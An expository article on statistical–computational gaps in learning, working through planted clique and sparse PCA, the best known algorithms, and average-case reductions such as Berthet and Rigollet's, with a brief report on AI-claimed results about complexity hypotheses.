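# Statistical–computational gaps in learning, and whether human-level cognition could lie behind one

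## What a gap between enough data and enough computation is

A statistical–computational gap is a range of data size or signal strength in which the data are sufficient to solve a problem, but no known algorithm solves it in a feasible time. The lower end, the statistical threshold, is the least data or signal with which some procedure, however slow, can succeed. The upper end, the computational threshold, is the least with which a known fast algorithm succeeds. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026) describes such gaps in finding communities in networks, analysing data tables with more than two dimensions, and estimating from partly corrupted data.

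The idea is also relevant to machine learning. A large set of examples could contain enough information for an unlimited computer to work out an ability, while every learner that finishes in a reasonable time misses it. Whether human-level cognition could be such an ability depends partly on how these gaps work. The best-studied cases, finding a hidden group in a random network and finding a hidden direction in a cloud of points, are much simpler than cognition.

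### Sample size, running time and hard inputs

Statisticians have long asked how much data is enough. In *Planted Clique as a Case Study for Statistical-Computational Gaps*, Merrill and Tsilivis begin with an example from Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 considered Muriel Bristol's claim that she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. If she were guessing, each cup would be a coin flip, and she would name ten in a row correctly about once in a thousand attempts. Ten cups are therefore enough for a fairly convincing test, while three are too few. The number of observations, here cups, is called the sample size.

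Turning Bristol's answers into a verdict takes almost no calculation. In other problems, calculation is most of the work. Computer scientists measure it by running time, the number of elementary steps an algorithm takes as a function of the input size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number is bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. For the same n, a quasi-polynomial running time of n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰ steps, and an exponential running time of 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹.

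Theorists usually formalize "feasible" as "computable in polynomial time". This is imperfect, since n¹⁰⁰ is also a polynomial. Polynomial time describes how running time grows with n, not how long any single computation takes. Theorists therefore study a sequence of problems in which n tends to infinity, and a worked example at one size can only illustrate the trend.

Difficulty also depends on which inputs count. A problem is hard in the worst case if every fast algorithm fails on at least some inputs, and hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on typical inputs from a stated random distribution. For example, finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest set of points that are all linked to each other, is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that worked on all networks would therefore yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Yet *Computational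 Complexity of Statistics* (Wein, 2025) notes that fast algorithms can find cliques in random networks if the clique is large enough. Statistical problems involve random data, so the relevant kind of hardness is average-case, which a proof of worst-case hardness does not establish.

### A clique hidden in a random graph

Take n points, called vertices, and flip a fair coin for each pair to decide whether an edge joins them. The result is an Erdős–Rényi random graph. Now choose k of the vertices at random and add every missing edge among them. Those k vertices form the planted clique, and the problem is to find them from the graph alone. One can picture a million people, any two of whom are acquainted with probability 1/2, except for forty who all know one another. The solver knows n, k and the whole recipe, and lacks only the outcomes of the random choices. (The location has to be random.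 If it were fixed, as Wein notes, a trivial program with the answer written into it would succeed.)

Whether the graph determines the answer depends on how many cliques of size k arise by accident. A set of k vertices contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, and it forms a clique only if every one of those coins comes up "edge", which has probability $2^{-k(k-1)/2}$. Multiplying by the number of possible sets gives the expected number of accidental cliques:

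$$\binom{n}{k}\,2^{-k(k-1)/2}\;\le\; n^k\,2^{-k(k-1)/2} \;=\; 2^{\,k\left(\log_2 n-\frac{k-1}{2}\right)}.$$

If k is slightly above 2 log₂ n, the bracket in the exponent is negative and the expected number of accidental cliques shrinks to zero as n grows. The probability that at least one exists cannot exceed this expected number, so any clique of size k is almost certainly the planted one, and an exhaustive search finds it. If k is slightly below 2 log₂ n, there are many accidental cliques. The recipe produces the observed graph with the same probability whichever of its cliques of size k was planted, so each is equally likely to be the planted one and the solver can only guess. Mao (2025), in *A Tutorial on the Method of Orthogonal Polynomials for Random Graphs*, proves the stronger result that, for any fixed ε > 0 and k below (2 − ε) log₂ n, no test for whether the graph contains a planted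 clique does better than guessing in the limit of large n. The statistical threshold is therefore about 2 log₂ n.

For n = 1,000,000, 2 log₂ n is 39.9, so a planted clique of about 40 vertices suffices in principle. The expected number of accidental 40-cliques is around 10⁻⁴³. The expected number of accidental cliques already falls below one at 34 vertices, because 2 log₂ n is only the leading term of the formula. The most likely false answer replaces one member of the planted clique with an outside vertex connected to the other 39, and the expected number of these is below one in ten thousand.

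Finding the clique by checking every set of 40 vertices is infeasible. There are roughly 10¹⁹² such sets in a million vertices, so a machine that checked 10¹⁸ sets a second would need 10¹⁷⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. A program could search faster by building cliques up one vertex at a time and dropping each set as soon as an edge is missing. But a graph of this size contains more than 10⁴⁶ accidental cliques of 16 vertices, and the program would have to go through them. In general, searches of this sort take quasi-polynomial time.

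Fast methods rely on cruder evidence, and the simplest kind, the number of neighbours a vertex has, shows where their limit comes from. In a random graph on n = 1,000,000 vertices, a vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 500, or √n/2. Belonging to a planted clique of size k adds about k/2 neighbours. For k = 40 that is 20 extra neighbours, too few to stand out from the random variation. For k = 1,000 it is 500, a full standard deviation. In general, k/2 and √n/2 become comparable when k is about √n.

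No known polynomial-time algorithm finds planted cliques whose size grows more slowly than √n. The figure of 1,000 is a scale rather than a sharp limit. Kunisky and Mao (2026), in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques*, cite a method that reaches about 0.61√n, or about 610 vertices here, and they lower the constant further with algorithms whose running time grows as a higher power of n.

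Clique sizes thus fall into three regions. The problem is impossible below about 2 log₂ n. It is "easy" from a constant multiple of √n upwards, which in Wein's formal sense means that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, however intricate. Researchers call the region in between "hard", and the planted clique conjecture is that it really is. In the form that Kunisky and Mao describe as widely believed, no polynomial-time algorithm succeeds when k is at most $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for some fixed ε above zero.

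### Detection and recovery

The planted clique problem includes two tasks: detection, which is deciding whether a graph has a planted clique or was generated purely by coin flips, and recovery, which is identifying the clique's members. Theorists score a detection test by adding its probability of a false alarm to its probability of a miss, so blind guessing scores 1. Strong detection requires this sum to go to zero as n grows, while weak detection only requires it to stay below 1 by a fixed margin. Exact recovery requires identifying all k members correctly with probability tending to 1, and looser versions allow some errors.

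An algorithm that exactly recovers a planted clique can also detect one, because we can check whether the k vertices it returns form a clique. In a purely random graph no clique of that size exists, so the check fails. The converse does not hold in general. Suppose the hidden group is only slightly denser than its surroundings, with 15,000 vertices out of a million and each internal edge present with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50. The group adds about 2.25 million edges to the graph. The total number of edges normally varies by about 354,000, so counting edges is enough to detect the group. But the count doesn't show which vertices belong to it, and each member gains only about 300 neighbours, less than the normal variation of about 500. Wein reports that in some regimes of this problem, known as planted dense subgraph, the best known fast algorithms for detection succeed where those for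 recovery fail.

For planted clique, detection and recovery have the same known thresholds. Theorists have also found a way to turn a fast detection algorithm into a fast recovery algorithm, although Wein calls it quite specific to cliques. The distinction matters when someone claims that a problem lies behind a gap, because the claim may be true of recovering the structure but not of detecting it.

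### Sparse principal component analysis

Planted clique has no strong practical motivation, and Wein attributes its popularity largely to its connections with other problems. Sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is closer to real data analysis. Ordinary PCA finds the direction along which data points vary most. Sparse PCA assumes that only a few of the measured quantities contribute to that direction. For example, a study might measure thousands of genes in each patient, with one biological process making a handful of them vary together.

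In the standard model, each of N samples is a list of n numbers drawn from the bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution $\mathcal{N}(0,\, I_n+\beta xx^{\top})$. The variance is 1 + β along a hidden direction x and 1 in every direction perpendicular to x, and β is called the signal strength. The vector x has length 1 and exactly k non-zero entries, each equal to $+1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$. The task is to recover x up to its sign, since x and −x give the same distribution.

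Wein gives the regions for the case where N grows in proportion to n, with $k=n^a$ for some a between 0 and 1 and $\beta=n^b$:

- recovery is impossible when $b<\frac{1}{2}(a-1)$;
- it is possible by exhaustive search, with no known polynomial-time algorithm, when $\frac{1}{2}(a-1)<b<\min\{0,\,a-\frac{1}{2}\}$;
- polynomial-time algorithms exist when $b>0$ or $b>a-\frac{1}{2}$.

Suppose there are a million samples, a million measurements per sample, and 100 non-zero entries in x. Then a = 1/3, and the boundaries lie at b = −1/3 and b = −1/6, which correspond to β = 0.01 and β = 0.1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which the exponents leave out, no method can find a hidden direction with variance 1.001, while one with variance 1.5 is easy to find. If the variance is 1.03, there is enough data to find the direction, but no known fast method can do it.

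The upper boundary arises for the same kind of reason as the √n in planted clique. A measurement that belongs to the hidden direction has variance 1 + β/k, which is 1.001 when β = 0.1. Estimating a variance from a million samples gives a typical error of about 0.0014, so once β falls much below 0.1, single measurements no longer stand out when examined separately. An exhaustive search pools the evidence from all 100 measurements and works for β down to about 0.01, but it must try about 10⁴⁴² sets of 100 measurements.

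The width of the hard region depends on how sparse the direction is. With n and N still at a million, the formulas give:

| Non-zero entries (k) | Impossible below β of about | Known fast methods work above β of about |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 |

The ratio between the two columns peaks at about 32 when k is near √n. For larger k, the fast methods gain nothing from sparsity and need a β of about 1 regardless of k, while the statistical threshold keeps rising towards that value.

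### Why gaps appear when the unknowns grow with the data

For most of its history, statistics dealt with a fixed number of unknowns and a growing sample. Wein observes that gaps tend not to occur in that setting, and sparse PCA illustrates why. If n is fixed at 50 and k at 5, there are 2,118,760 ways to choose five measurements out of fifty, however large the sample, so exhaustive search still takes little computation. Simpler methods also succeed eventually, because their estimate of each measurement's variance becomes arbitrarily accurate as the sample grows.

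The problems that have these gaps belong to high-dimensional statistics, which Maleki and colleagues define as the setting where the number of measured features is proportional to the sample size or exceeds it. *Average-case complexity in statistical inference* (2025), the write-up of a research seminar, names high dimensionality and randomness of measurement as the two distinctive features of such modern problems. In planted clique, each new vertex adds both coin flips to examine and candidate cliques.

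Each pair of vertices inside a candidate clique would be connected by chance with probability 1/2, so finding it connected supplies one bit of evidence. A 40-clique supplies 780 bits, which is more than the roughly 638 needed to single out one of 10¹⁹² candidates. The statistical threshold depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, while the running time of an exhaustive search depends on the number itself.

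That mismatch would not matter if a search could approach the answer in stages, but here the partial answers look like noise. Any ten members of the planted 40-clique form a clique of ten, but a random graph on a million vertices contains about 10⁴⁰ such cliques by chance, so finding one is not evidence of a planted clique. A procedure can detect the structure only if it already has a good part of it. Maleki and colleagues make a related point when they write that dimensionality is rarely the fundamental obstacle, because structure such as sparsity makes inference possible. The open question is whether an efficient procedure can find that structure.

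### Why "hard" is a conjecture

Showing that a region is easy takes an algorithm and a proof that it works. Showing that a region is impossible takes a statistical argument that covers all procedures at once, as Mao's does for small cliques. Proving that a region is hard would require ruling out every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. No such proof exists for planted clique or sparse PCA.

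A proof that planted clique is hard would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, by showing that P and NP differ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm decides in polynomial time on every input. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers come with a certificate that is quick to check. A clique is such a certificate, since anyone can check that all its pairs have edges. If P and NP were the same class, a fast algorithm would find cliques in any graph, including random ones, and planted clique would not be hard. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) quotes the complexity theorist Michael Sipser as saying "There's no road map" for proving that P and NP differ.

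Assuming that P and NP differ does not settle the question either, because it guarantees only that some inputs are difficult and leaves open how common they are. Wein writes that researchers currently lack the tools to derive the hardness of these statistical problems from that assumption. The evidence for the conjecture is instead the long failure to find better algorithms, links between problems, and proofs that particular families of algorithms fail.

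Long-trusted assumptions about hardness can come into doubt, as one did in autumn 2026. In October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds, roughly, that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed it around 25 years earlier, and hundreds of studies rely on it. They and Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis, were helping to organise an independent review of the claims when The Standard interviewed them for *Shock, vindication, regret*. In November Anthropic made a claim in the opposite direction, publishing a proof that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant of a matrix, has no efficient formula of a certain algebraic kind. Software had checked that proof, but no human mathematician had, according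 to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains that neither result, if it stands, decides whether P equals NP. Neither yields a faster algorithm for planted clique, a problem about typical inputs that theorists can already solve in quasi-polynomial time.

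## What the best known algorithms achieve

The oldest evidence that the hard regions are real is that nobody has found a fast algorithm for them. Mark Jerrum and Luděk Kučera independently posed the planted clique problem in the first half of the 1990s, and theorists have since tried many approaches. The strength of this evidence depends on what they tried and where each attempt stopped. With the clique size written as k = λ√n, progress on the constant means a smaller λ.

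### Counting neighbours

Kučera's method returns the k vertices with the most neighbours. A clique member's k/2 extra neighbours amount to one standard deviation when k is about √n, but in a large graph some outsiders exceed the average by more than that by chance. Among a million outsiders, the highest count is nearly five standard deviations above average, and this number of standard deviations grows in proportion to √(log n). The method therefore needs k to be at least a constant times √(n log n).

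Dekel, Gurel-Gurevich and Peres (2010), in *Finding Hidden Cliques in Linear Time with High Probability*, give a short proof that uses a threshold of n/2 + k/4 neighbours, halfway between the clique and non-clique vertices. The probability that any vertex falls on the wrong side is at most $2(n+k)e^{-k^2/8n}$. For n = 1,000,000, that bound drops below 1 only when k exceeds about 10,800, more than ten times √n.

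### Letting high-scoring vertices count for more

In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov, in *Finding a large hidden clique in a random graph*, removed the logarithm by using an eigenvector of the graph's matrix. One can compute such an eigenvector by repeated scoring. Write +1 for each edge and −1 for each missing edge, and give every vertex a score of 1. Then replace each vertex's score with the sum of its neighbours' scores minus the sum of its non-neighbours' scores, shrink all the scores by a common factor, and repeat. The first round just reproduces the neighbour counts. In later rounds a high-scoring neighbour is worth more than a low-scoring one, and since clique members all neighbour one another, they push each other's scores up. Eventually the scores settle into fixed proportions, and that list of scores is the leading eigenvector. (Alon and colleagues used the second eigenvector,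 because in a matrix with 0 for missing edges the leading one mostly reflects how dense the graph is overall.)

If λ is large enough, the k highest entries include at least half of the clique. A vertex outside the clique is adjacent to about half of these candidates and a clique member to clearly more, so counting neighbours among the candidates separates them. According to Kunisky and Mao, this version needs λ = 10 and runs in about n³ time. On a million vertices that means a clique of 10,000, hardly smaller than simple neighbour counting requires. The advantage grows with n, because the √(log n) factor in the size that neighbour counting requires eventually exceeds any constant.

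A pruning method does better. Feige and Ron (2010), in *Finding hidden cliques in linear time*, introduced a simple algorithm that takes about n² steps, and Dekel and colleagues made a similar one more reliable. The Dekel algorithm draws a random sample of the vertices, keeps only those outside the sample that have unusually many neighbours in it, and repeats this on the survivors. Because it has not yet examined the edges among the survivors, they form a new, smaller planted clique problem. At λ = 1.65, a round keeps 14.8% of all vertices and 38.5% of the clique. Since √0.148 is 0.385, λ stays the same. If λ starts higher, it rises with every round until the clique is easy to find. A refinement works down to λ = 1.261.

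### Message passing

The eigenvector method's limit is λ = 1. Deshpande and Montanari (2013), in *Finding Hidden Cliques of Size √(N/e) in Nearly Linear Time*, show that for any fixed λ below 1 the leading eigenvectors are essentially no closer to the clique than a random direction. They point out that the method doesn't use the fact that the clique is a tiny part of the graph. If one vertex in two thousand belongs to the clique, a slightly above-average score is almost certainly due to chance, and a vertex with that score should have almost no influence on the others.

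Deshpande and Montanari therefore pass each score through a steeply rising function before adding the scores up. When vertex i passes a score to vertex j, they also leave out whatever j contributed in the previous round, so that j's own score does not come back to it. This procedure is a form of message passing, a standard technique for approximating probabilities in networks.

Leaving out the echo makes it possible to calculate what happens in a very large graph. After t rounds the outsiders' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the clique members' scores follow one of the same width centred on $\mu_t$, measured in standard deviations. If g is the function applied to the scores and Z is a standard bell-curve variable, then

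$$\mu_{t+1}=\lambda\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[g(\mu_t+Z)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g(Z)^2]}},\qquad \mu_1=\lambda.$$

Leaving the scores unchanged, g(z) = z, gives $\mu_{t+1}=\lambda\mu_t$, which grows only if λ > 1, the same limit as for the eigenvector method. The best choice is $g(z)=e^{\mu_t z}$, which gives $\mu_{t+1}=\lambda e^{\mu_t^2/2}$. With λ = 0.7, the clique's lead over successive rounds is 0.70, 0.89, 1.04, 1.21, 1.45, 2.01 and 5.23, and after one more round the clique is unmistakable. With λ = 0.5, the lead levels off at about 0.60. The threshold is λ = 1/√e ≈ 0.607, above which the equation $\mu=\lambda e^{\mu^2/2}$ has no solution.

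The algorithm takes about n² log n steps, which is nearly linear in the size of the input, since reading the graph takes about n²/2. Deshpande and Montanari asked whether √(n/e) might be a fundamental limit for algorithms this fast, and a related calculation on tree-like graphs gave them some reason to think so.

### Guessing a few members

Alon and colleagues also showed how to strengthen any of these methods by guessing members of the clique. If a guessed vertex is in the clique, keeping only its neighbours preserves the rest of the clique but removes about half of the vertices outside it. Then k barely changes, n roughly halves, and λ rises by a factor of about √2. Correctly guessing a "seed set" of s members raises λ by a factor of about $2^{s/2}$.

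The seed sets that lie inside the clique are not known in advance, so the algorithm runs the base method on many seed sets and checks whether any run finds a clique. A random vertex is in the clique with probability λ/√n, so roughly $n^{s/2}$ random seed sets are enough. Adding a vertex to the seed set reduces the size of the smallest findable clique by a factor of √2 and multiplies the running time by √n.

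The number of seeds depends on λ but not on n, so any fixed λ, however small, counts as easy. If the clique instead has size $n^{1/2-\delta}$, then λ = $n^{-\delta}$, and bringing λ back up to a constant takes about 2δ log₂ n seeds. That number grows with n, so the running time becomes quasi-polynomial, as it is for exhaustive search.

Dekel and colleagues prove that correctly guessing log₂ n + 1 members of the clique is enough to find all the others, provided k grows faster than log n · log log n. For a million vertices, that is 21 members. A vertex outside the clique neighbours all 21 with a probability of about one in two million, so on average fewer than one outside vertex does. The hard part of finding a clique of 500 is therefore finding the first twenty or so members.

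### The trade-off as of 2026

Kunisky and Mao ask what power of n the running time must have for each λ. Their algorithms place a small pattern with v vertices, such as a tree, on the graph in every possible way, multiply the +1s and −1s along the pattern's edges for each placement, and add up the products. In a purely random graph the products tend to cancel, while every placement inside a planted clique contributes +1.

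Across a family of M patterns, the clique contributes about $Mk^v$ to the total, and the random variation is about $\sqrt{M\,n^v\,v!}$. If M grows like $c^v v!$, the ratio of the two is $(\lambda\sqrt{c})^v$, where $\lambda = k/\sqrt{n}$. This ratio increases with v whenever λ > 1/√c, so a family with a larger c reveals smaller cliques.

For trees, a nineteenth-century counting formula gives c = e, and the limit is λ = 0.607 again. Specialists already understood that Deshpande and Montanari's message passing amounts to counting trees in this signed sense. The next family consists of patterns that can contain loops but are roughly tree-like (treewidth at most 2). For these, c is about 9.07, and the limit falls to λ = 0.332. Kunisky and Mao count them using fast matrix multiplication, which takes at most about $n^{2.3712}$ steps for two n × n matrices. They obtain most of their other results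 by counting trees for many seed sets at once.

The table gives the exponent of n in the running time, for algorithms that may make random choices.

| Smallest clique, as a multiple of √n | Exponent from earlier methods | Exponent from Kunisky and Mao |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6066 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.4289 | 2.50 | 2.04 |
| 0.3320 | 3.00 | 2.37 |
| 0.2145 | 3.50 | 2.79 |
| 0.1517 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.1073 | 4.50 | 3.72 |
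| 0.0759 | 5.00 | 4.20 |

Many theorists suspect that multiplying matrices takes only about n² steps. If so, the new algorithm finds cliques of 0.332√n in nearly linear time, and √(n/e) was only the limit of one method. But these results are for n tending to infinity. The proof allows patterns of at most log₂ n/(5 log₂ log₂ n) vertices, which is less than one when n is a million.

Between 1998 and 2026 the constant λ fell from 10 to 0.332 and the running time fell from n³ to about $n^{2.37}$, but the clique size in every result is still a constant times $n^{1/2}$. For small λ, the exponent of the running time is at most log₂(1/λ) + 0.978, so halving the clique size still multiplies the running time by about n, as it did with seed sets alone. The new work lowers the exponent by about 0.8 but does not change how fast it grows as λ shrinks. When λ shrinks like a power of n, the exponent grows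 with log n and the algorithm no longer runs in polynomial time.

Kunisky and Mao list other approaches that also reach only k equal to some unspecified constant times √n: convex optimisation, gradient descent and a variant of a random-walk search. Dekel and colleagues mention a proposal by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan that would lower the exponent, finding cliques of roughly $n^{1/3}$ vertices, but it requires maximising a certain cubic expression, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time. Similarly, sufficiently rich families of Kunisky and Mao's patterns would reveal cliques of size $n^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, but nobody knows how to compute the sums in polynomial time.

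### Sparse PCA

In sparse PCA, the solver has N samples of n measurements and looks for a direction with k non-zero entries and signal strength β. Diagonal thresholding, which Iain Johnstone and Arthur Lu proposed, is the counterpart of counting neighbours. It estimates each measurement's variance separately, keeps the measurements with the largest variances, and runs ordinary PCA on those. A relevant measurement's excess variance, β/k, must exceed the estimation error, which is typically about 1/√N. Because the largest error among n measurements is greater than the typical one, this takes on the order of k² log n/β² samples.

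Covariance thresholding also uses the relationships between measurements. The roughly k²/2 pairs of relevant measurements each have a covariance of β/k or −β/k. The method sets all small estimated covariances to zero and takes the leading eigenvector of what remains. Pooling the pairs removes the logarithm from the limit on k, much as the eigenvector did for cliques. Ding, Kunisky and colleagues (2019) compare the guarantees in *Subexponential-Time Algorithms for Sparse PCA*. When the number of samples is proportional to n, diagonal thresholding tolerates k up to about √(n/log n), and covariance thresholding tolerates k up to about √n.

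Ideally, an algorithm would check every direction with k non-zero entries and pick the one with the greatest variance, but those directions form a scattered set that is hard to search. Semidefinite programming represents each direction x by the matrix $xx^{\top}$ and enlarges the set to include every matrix that meets a few simple conditions. The enlarged set is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents, so an algorithm can reach its best point by steady improvement, although that point may not correspond to any sparse direction. If even the highest value in the enlarged set is low, this certifies that no sparse direction has a large variance.

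The certificates take a long time to compute. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, put the running time of existing general-purpose solvers at n⁴ or more, which is at least 10²⁴ steps for a million measurements. Their algorithm needs only about n² steps when k is small, but the direction it returns may have on the order of k² non-zero entries instead of k. Wang, Berthet and Samworth (2016), in *Statistical and computational trade-offs in estimation of sparse principal components*, analyse a polynomial-time variant of the semidefinite method and show that, if planted clique is hard, then for some sample sizes no polynomial-time method reaches the best possible accuracy.

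Exhaustive search needs about k log n/β² samples. Ignoring constants, that is about 1,400 samples for n = 1,000,000, k = 100 and β = 1. With the same values, covariance thresholding needs about 10,000, diagonal thresholding about 140,000, and ordinary PCA, which ignores sparsity, a million.

### Paying for samples with running time

Ding and colleagues fill in the range between the fast methods and exhaustive search. Their algorithm guesses ℓ of the non-zero entries at once. For every choice of ℓ measurements and signs, it adds up those measurements in each sample, with their signs, and computes the variance of the sum. If all the guesses are right, the variance is ℓ(1 + βℓ/k) instead of ℓ, so the relative excess is ℓ times what a single measurement shows. Trying about $(2n)^{\ell}$ combinations also produces luckier accidents, but these grow only by a factor of √ℓ. The number of samples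 needed is therefore about

$$N\approx\frac{k^2\log n}{\ell\,\beta^2},\qquad\text{with running time } n^{O(\ell)}.$$

Setting ℓ = 1 gives diagonal thresholding, and ℓ = k gives exhaustive search. To recover the whole direction from a partial guess, the algorithm finds the best combination on half of the samples, then uses the other half to see which measurements vary together with it.

In the example with 100 non-zero entries, ℓ = 2 halves the number of samples needed but requires trying 2 × 10¹² combinations, and ℓ = 3 cuts the samples to a third but requires about 10¹⁸. Any fixed ℓ saves only a constant factor, as a fixed number of seeds does for planted clique. Reducing the samples from k² to $k^{1.5}$ requires ℓ of order √k, which pushes the running time far beyond polynomial. Extra computation helps less here than in planted clique, where a correct seed removes half of the remaining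 outsiders, because a correct guess only adds one more measurement's share of the signal. Ding and colleagues note that another group independently reached essentially the same running time with a different algorithm.

### How much the failure to improve counts for

The record favours a real barrier over bad luck. Over three decades, theorists have kept finding better algorithms, but these have improved only constants and running times. If improving the exponent were only a little harder, somebody would probably have done it by now.

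These attempts are less independent than they appear, though. Counting neighbours is the first round of the eigenvector method, message passing is the eigenvector method with a different weighting, and counting signed trees reproduces message passing. Because they are versions of one idea, the fact that they all stop near √n is not much more informative than one of them stopping there. Convex optimisation provides better evidence because it starts from a different principle.

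The history of √(n/e) is also a reason for caution. That constant remained the best known in nearly linear time for thirteen years, and Deshpande and Montanari had an argument for why it might be final. Yet seed sets had existed since 1998, and the technique that Kunisky and Mao use to count patterns quickly had existed since 1995. A long period without improvement can mean that nobody has combined the existing techniques. A widely believed conjecture may prolong it, since few people will spend years looking for an algorithm they think doesn't exist.

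For these reasons, the failures are stronger evidence about known methods than about all polynomial-time algorithms. They also suggest hardness only for problems that have attracted this much work, not for a newly defined problem with no known fast algorithm. Wein treats the lack of a better algorithm as a reason to look for proofs of hardness in some restricted sense, so that researchers can tell when further search is probably futile.

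## Hardness carried from one problem to another by reduction

Researchers have studied planted clique far longer than most problems that seem to have a gap, and reductions let them apply what they learned there to other problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a fast procedure that converts each instance of A into an instance of B whose answer also gives the answer for A. A fast algorithm for B would then yield one for A, so if A is hard, B is hard too. The converse does not follow. For example, planted clique reduces to sparse PCA, but a fast algorithm for planted clique would not by itself give one for sparse PCA, and would only remove one reason to think sparse PCA is hard.

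### What an average-case reduction must preserve

Most reductions in complexity theory concern worst-case hardness. A standard one reduces the logic problem 3-SAT to the problem of finding a large set of vertices with no edges among them. It builds a small cluster of vertices for each clause of the formula and adds edges between clusters, so that a large enough set exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Even if the formula is random, the resulting graph is made up of identical clusters, a structure that a random graph would almost never have. An algorithm could work on typical random graphs and still fail on all of these, so the reduction is not evidence that the problem is hard on average.

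An average-case reduction has to reproduce a probability distribution as well as a hidden structure. Theorists measure its accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If a reduction's output is within 0.01 of genuine sparse PCA data, any test errs on it at most one percentage point more often than on the genuine data. The same procedure must turn a purely random graph into pure noise and a graph with a planted clique into data with a hidden direction, with no label to distinguish them.

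The procedure should also lose as little signal as possible. If it turns a clique just below the computational threshold into a direction far below the one for sparse PCA, it leaves part of the hard region unexplained. Brennan and Bresler (2020), in *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage*, observe that these demands partly conflict, which makes such reductions difficult to design. But a reduction covers every polynomial-time algorithm, including those nobody has invented yet.

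### Turning a clique into a sparse direction

Berthet and Rigollet (2013), in *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA*, gave a reduction from planted clique to sparse PCA. Let the graph have M vertices and a clique of size K, and let the sparse PCA data consist, as before, of N samples of n measurements, with k non-zero entries in the hidden direction and signal strength β. The procedure fills a table with one row per measurement and one column per sample:

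1. Pick N vertices at random as the columns and half of all the vertices, chosen from the rest, as the rows.
2. Write +1 where the row vertex and the column vertex share an edge, and −1 where they don't.
3. Add rows of fresh coin flips until there are n of them, and shuffle the rows and the columns.
4. For each column, flip a coin, and on tails reverse every sign in the column.

Because the row and column vertices are different, each of the graph's coin flips appears in the table at most once. If the graph has no clique, every entry is an independent fair sign, so the variance is 1 in every direction.

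If there is a clique, some columns and some rows belong to it. A clique column has the same sign in all the clique rows, because all those edges exist and step 4 reverses them together. (Without step 4, the clique rows would also have an average above zero, which the model of sparse PCA does not allow.) Now take k of the clique rows and let x have the entry 1/√k in each of them and 0 elsewhere. A clique column has the value √k or −√k along x, whose square is k. For any other column the square averages 1. A fraction K/M of the columns belong to the clique, so the variance along x is

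$$1+\frac{(k-1)K}{M},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \beta=\frac{(k-1)K}{M}.$$

One discrepancy remains because the clique has a fixed number of members. Each clique vertex among the columns makes the next one slightly less likely, whereas genuine samples are independent. Berthet and Rigollet make this dependence negligible by using only a small part of the graph. For a test that may err 5% of the time, a graph with 1,600 vertices per sample reduces the total variation distance from genuine samples to 0.01. The combined procedure then detects cliques with an error of at most 6%, and their version of the planted clique conjecture is that no polynomial-time test does better than that.

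When K is about √M and M is a constant multiple of N, the signal strength β is about k/√N. With a million vertices, a clique of 1,000 and k = 100, the formula gives β = 0.099. Known fast methods need a β of about 0.1 for the same k and a million samples, ignoring constant factors. A fast test that worked for a substantially smaller β would therefore find cliques well below √M, which nobody can do quickly. Exhaustive search only needs a β of about √(k/N), up to a logarithm, so fast tests need a signal about √k times stronger.

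The theorem covers detection but not recovery, and its reduction produces samples made of +1s and −1s instead of Gaussian numbers. Berthet and Rigollet therefore considered tests that must work for every distribution in a broad family whose estimated variances are about as stable as those of Gaussian data. Their result does not rule out a fast test that works only when the data are exactly Gaussian.

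### From detection to estimation, and to Gaussian data

Wang and colleagues addressed the first limitation. The family of distributions in the 2013 result was too broad for estimating a direction, so they defined one in which the estimated variances are accurate along all sparse directions at once. They also used a weaker assumption about planted clique. In the range of sample sizes where fast methods fall short, the worst-case error of those methods exceeds the best possible error by a factor that grows without limit. With still more data, and under some extra conditions on the distribution, a fast method is as accurate as exhaustive search, because it can identify the non-zero entries and then estimate the direction by ordinary PCA on those few measurements.

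Gaussian data was harder to handle. Gao, Ma and Zhou gave the first reduction to the Gaussian model in 2017, and Brennan, Bresler and Huleihel gave another in *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018). When k is below √N, both reductions prove hardness only up to a β of about k²/N. For k = 100 and a million samples, this equals the statistical threshold, 0.01, so neither reduction shows a gap in that example. When k is larger than √N, the 2018 reduction matches the best algorithms.

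Brennan and Bresler (2019), in *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA*, traced the loss to the step that turns vertices directly into samples. A clique forms a pattern in both the rows and the columns of the graph's matrix. In a table of samples, only the measurements have a hidden structure, because the samples are independent of one another, so the conversion destroys half of the pattern. The table of estimated covariances, which lists how strongly each pair of measurements varies together, has the pattern along both axes. Brennan and Bresler therefore turn the graph into a covariance table first, then generate samples with exactly those covariances. The first step is the harder one, because the entries of a covariance table depend on one another while the edges of a random graph do not.

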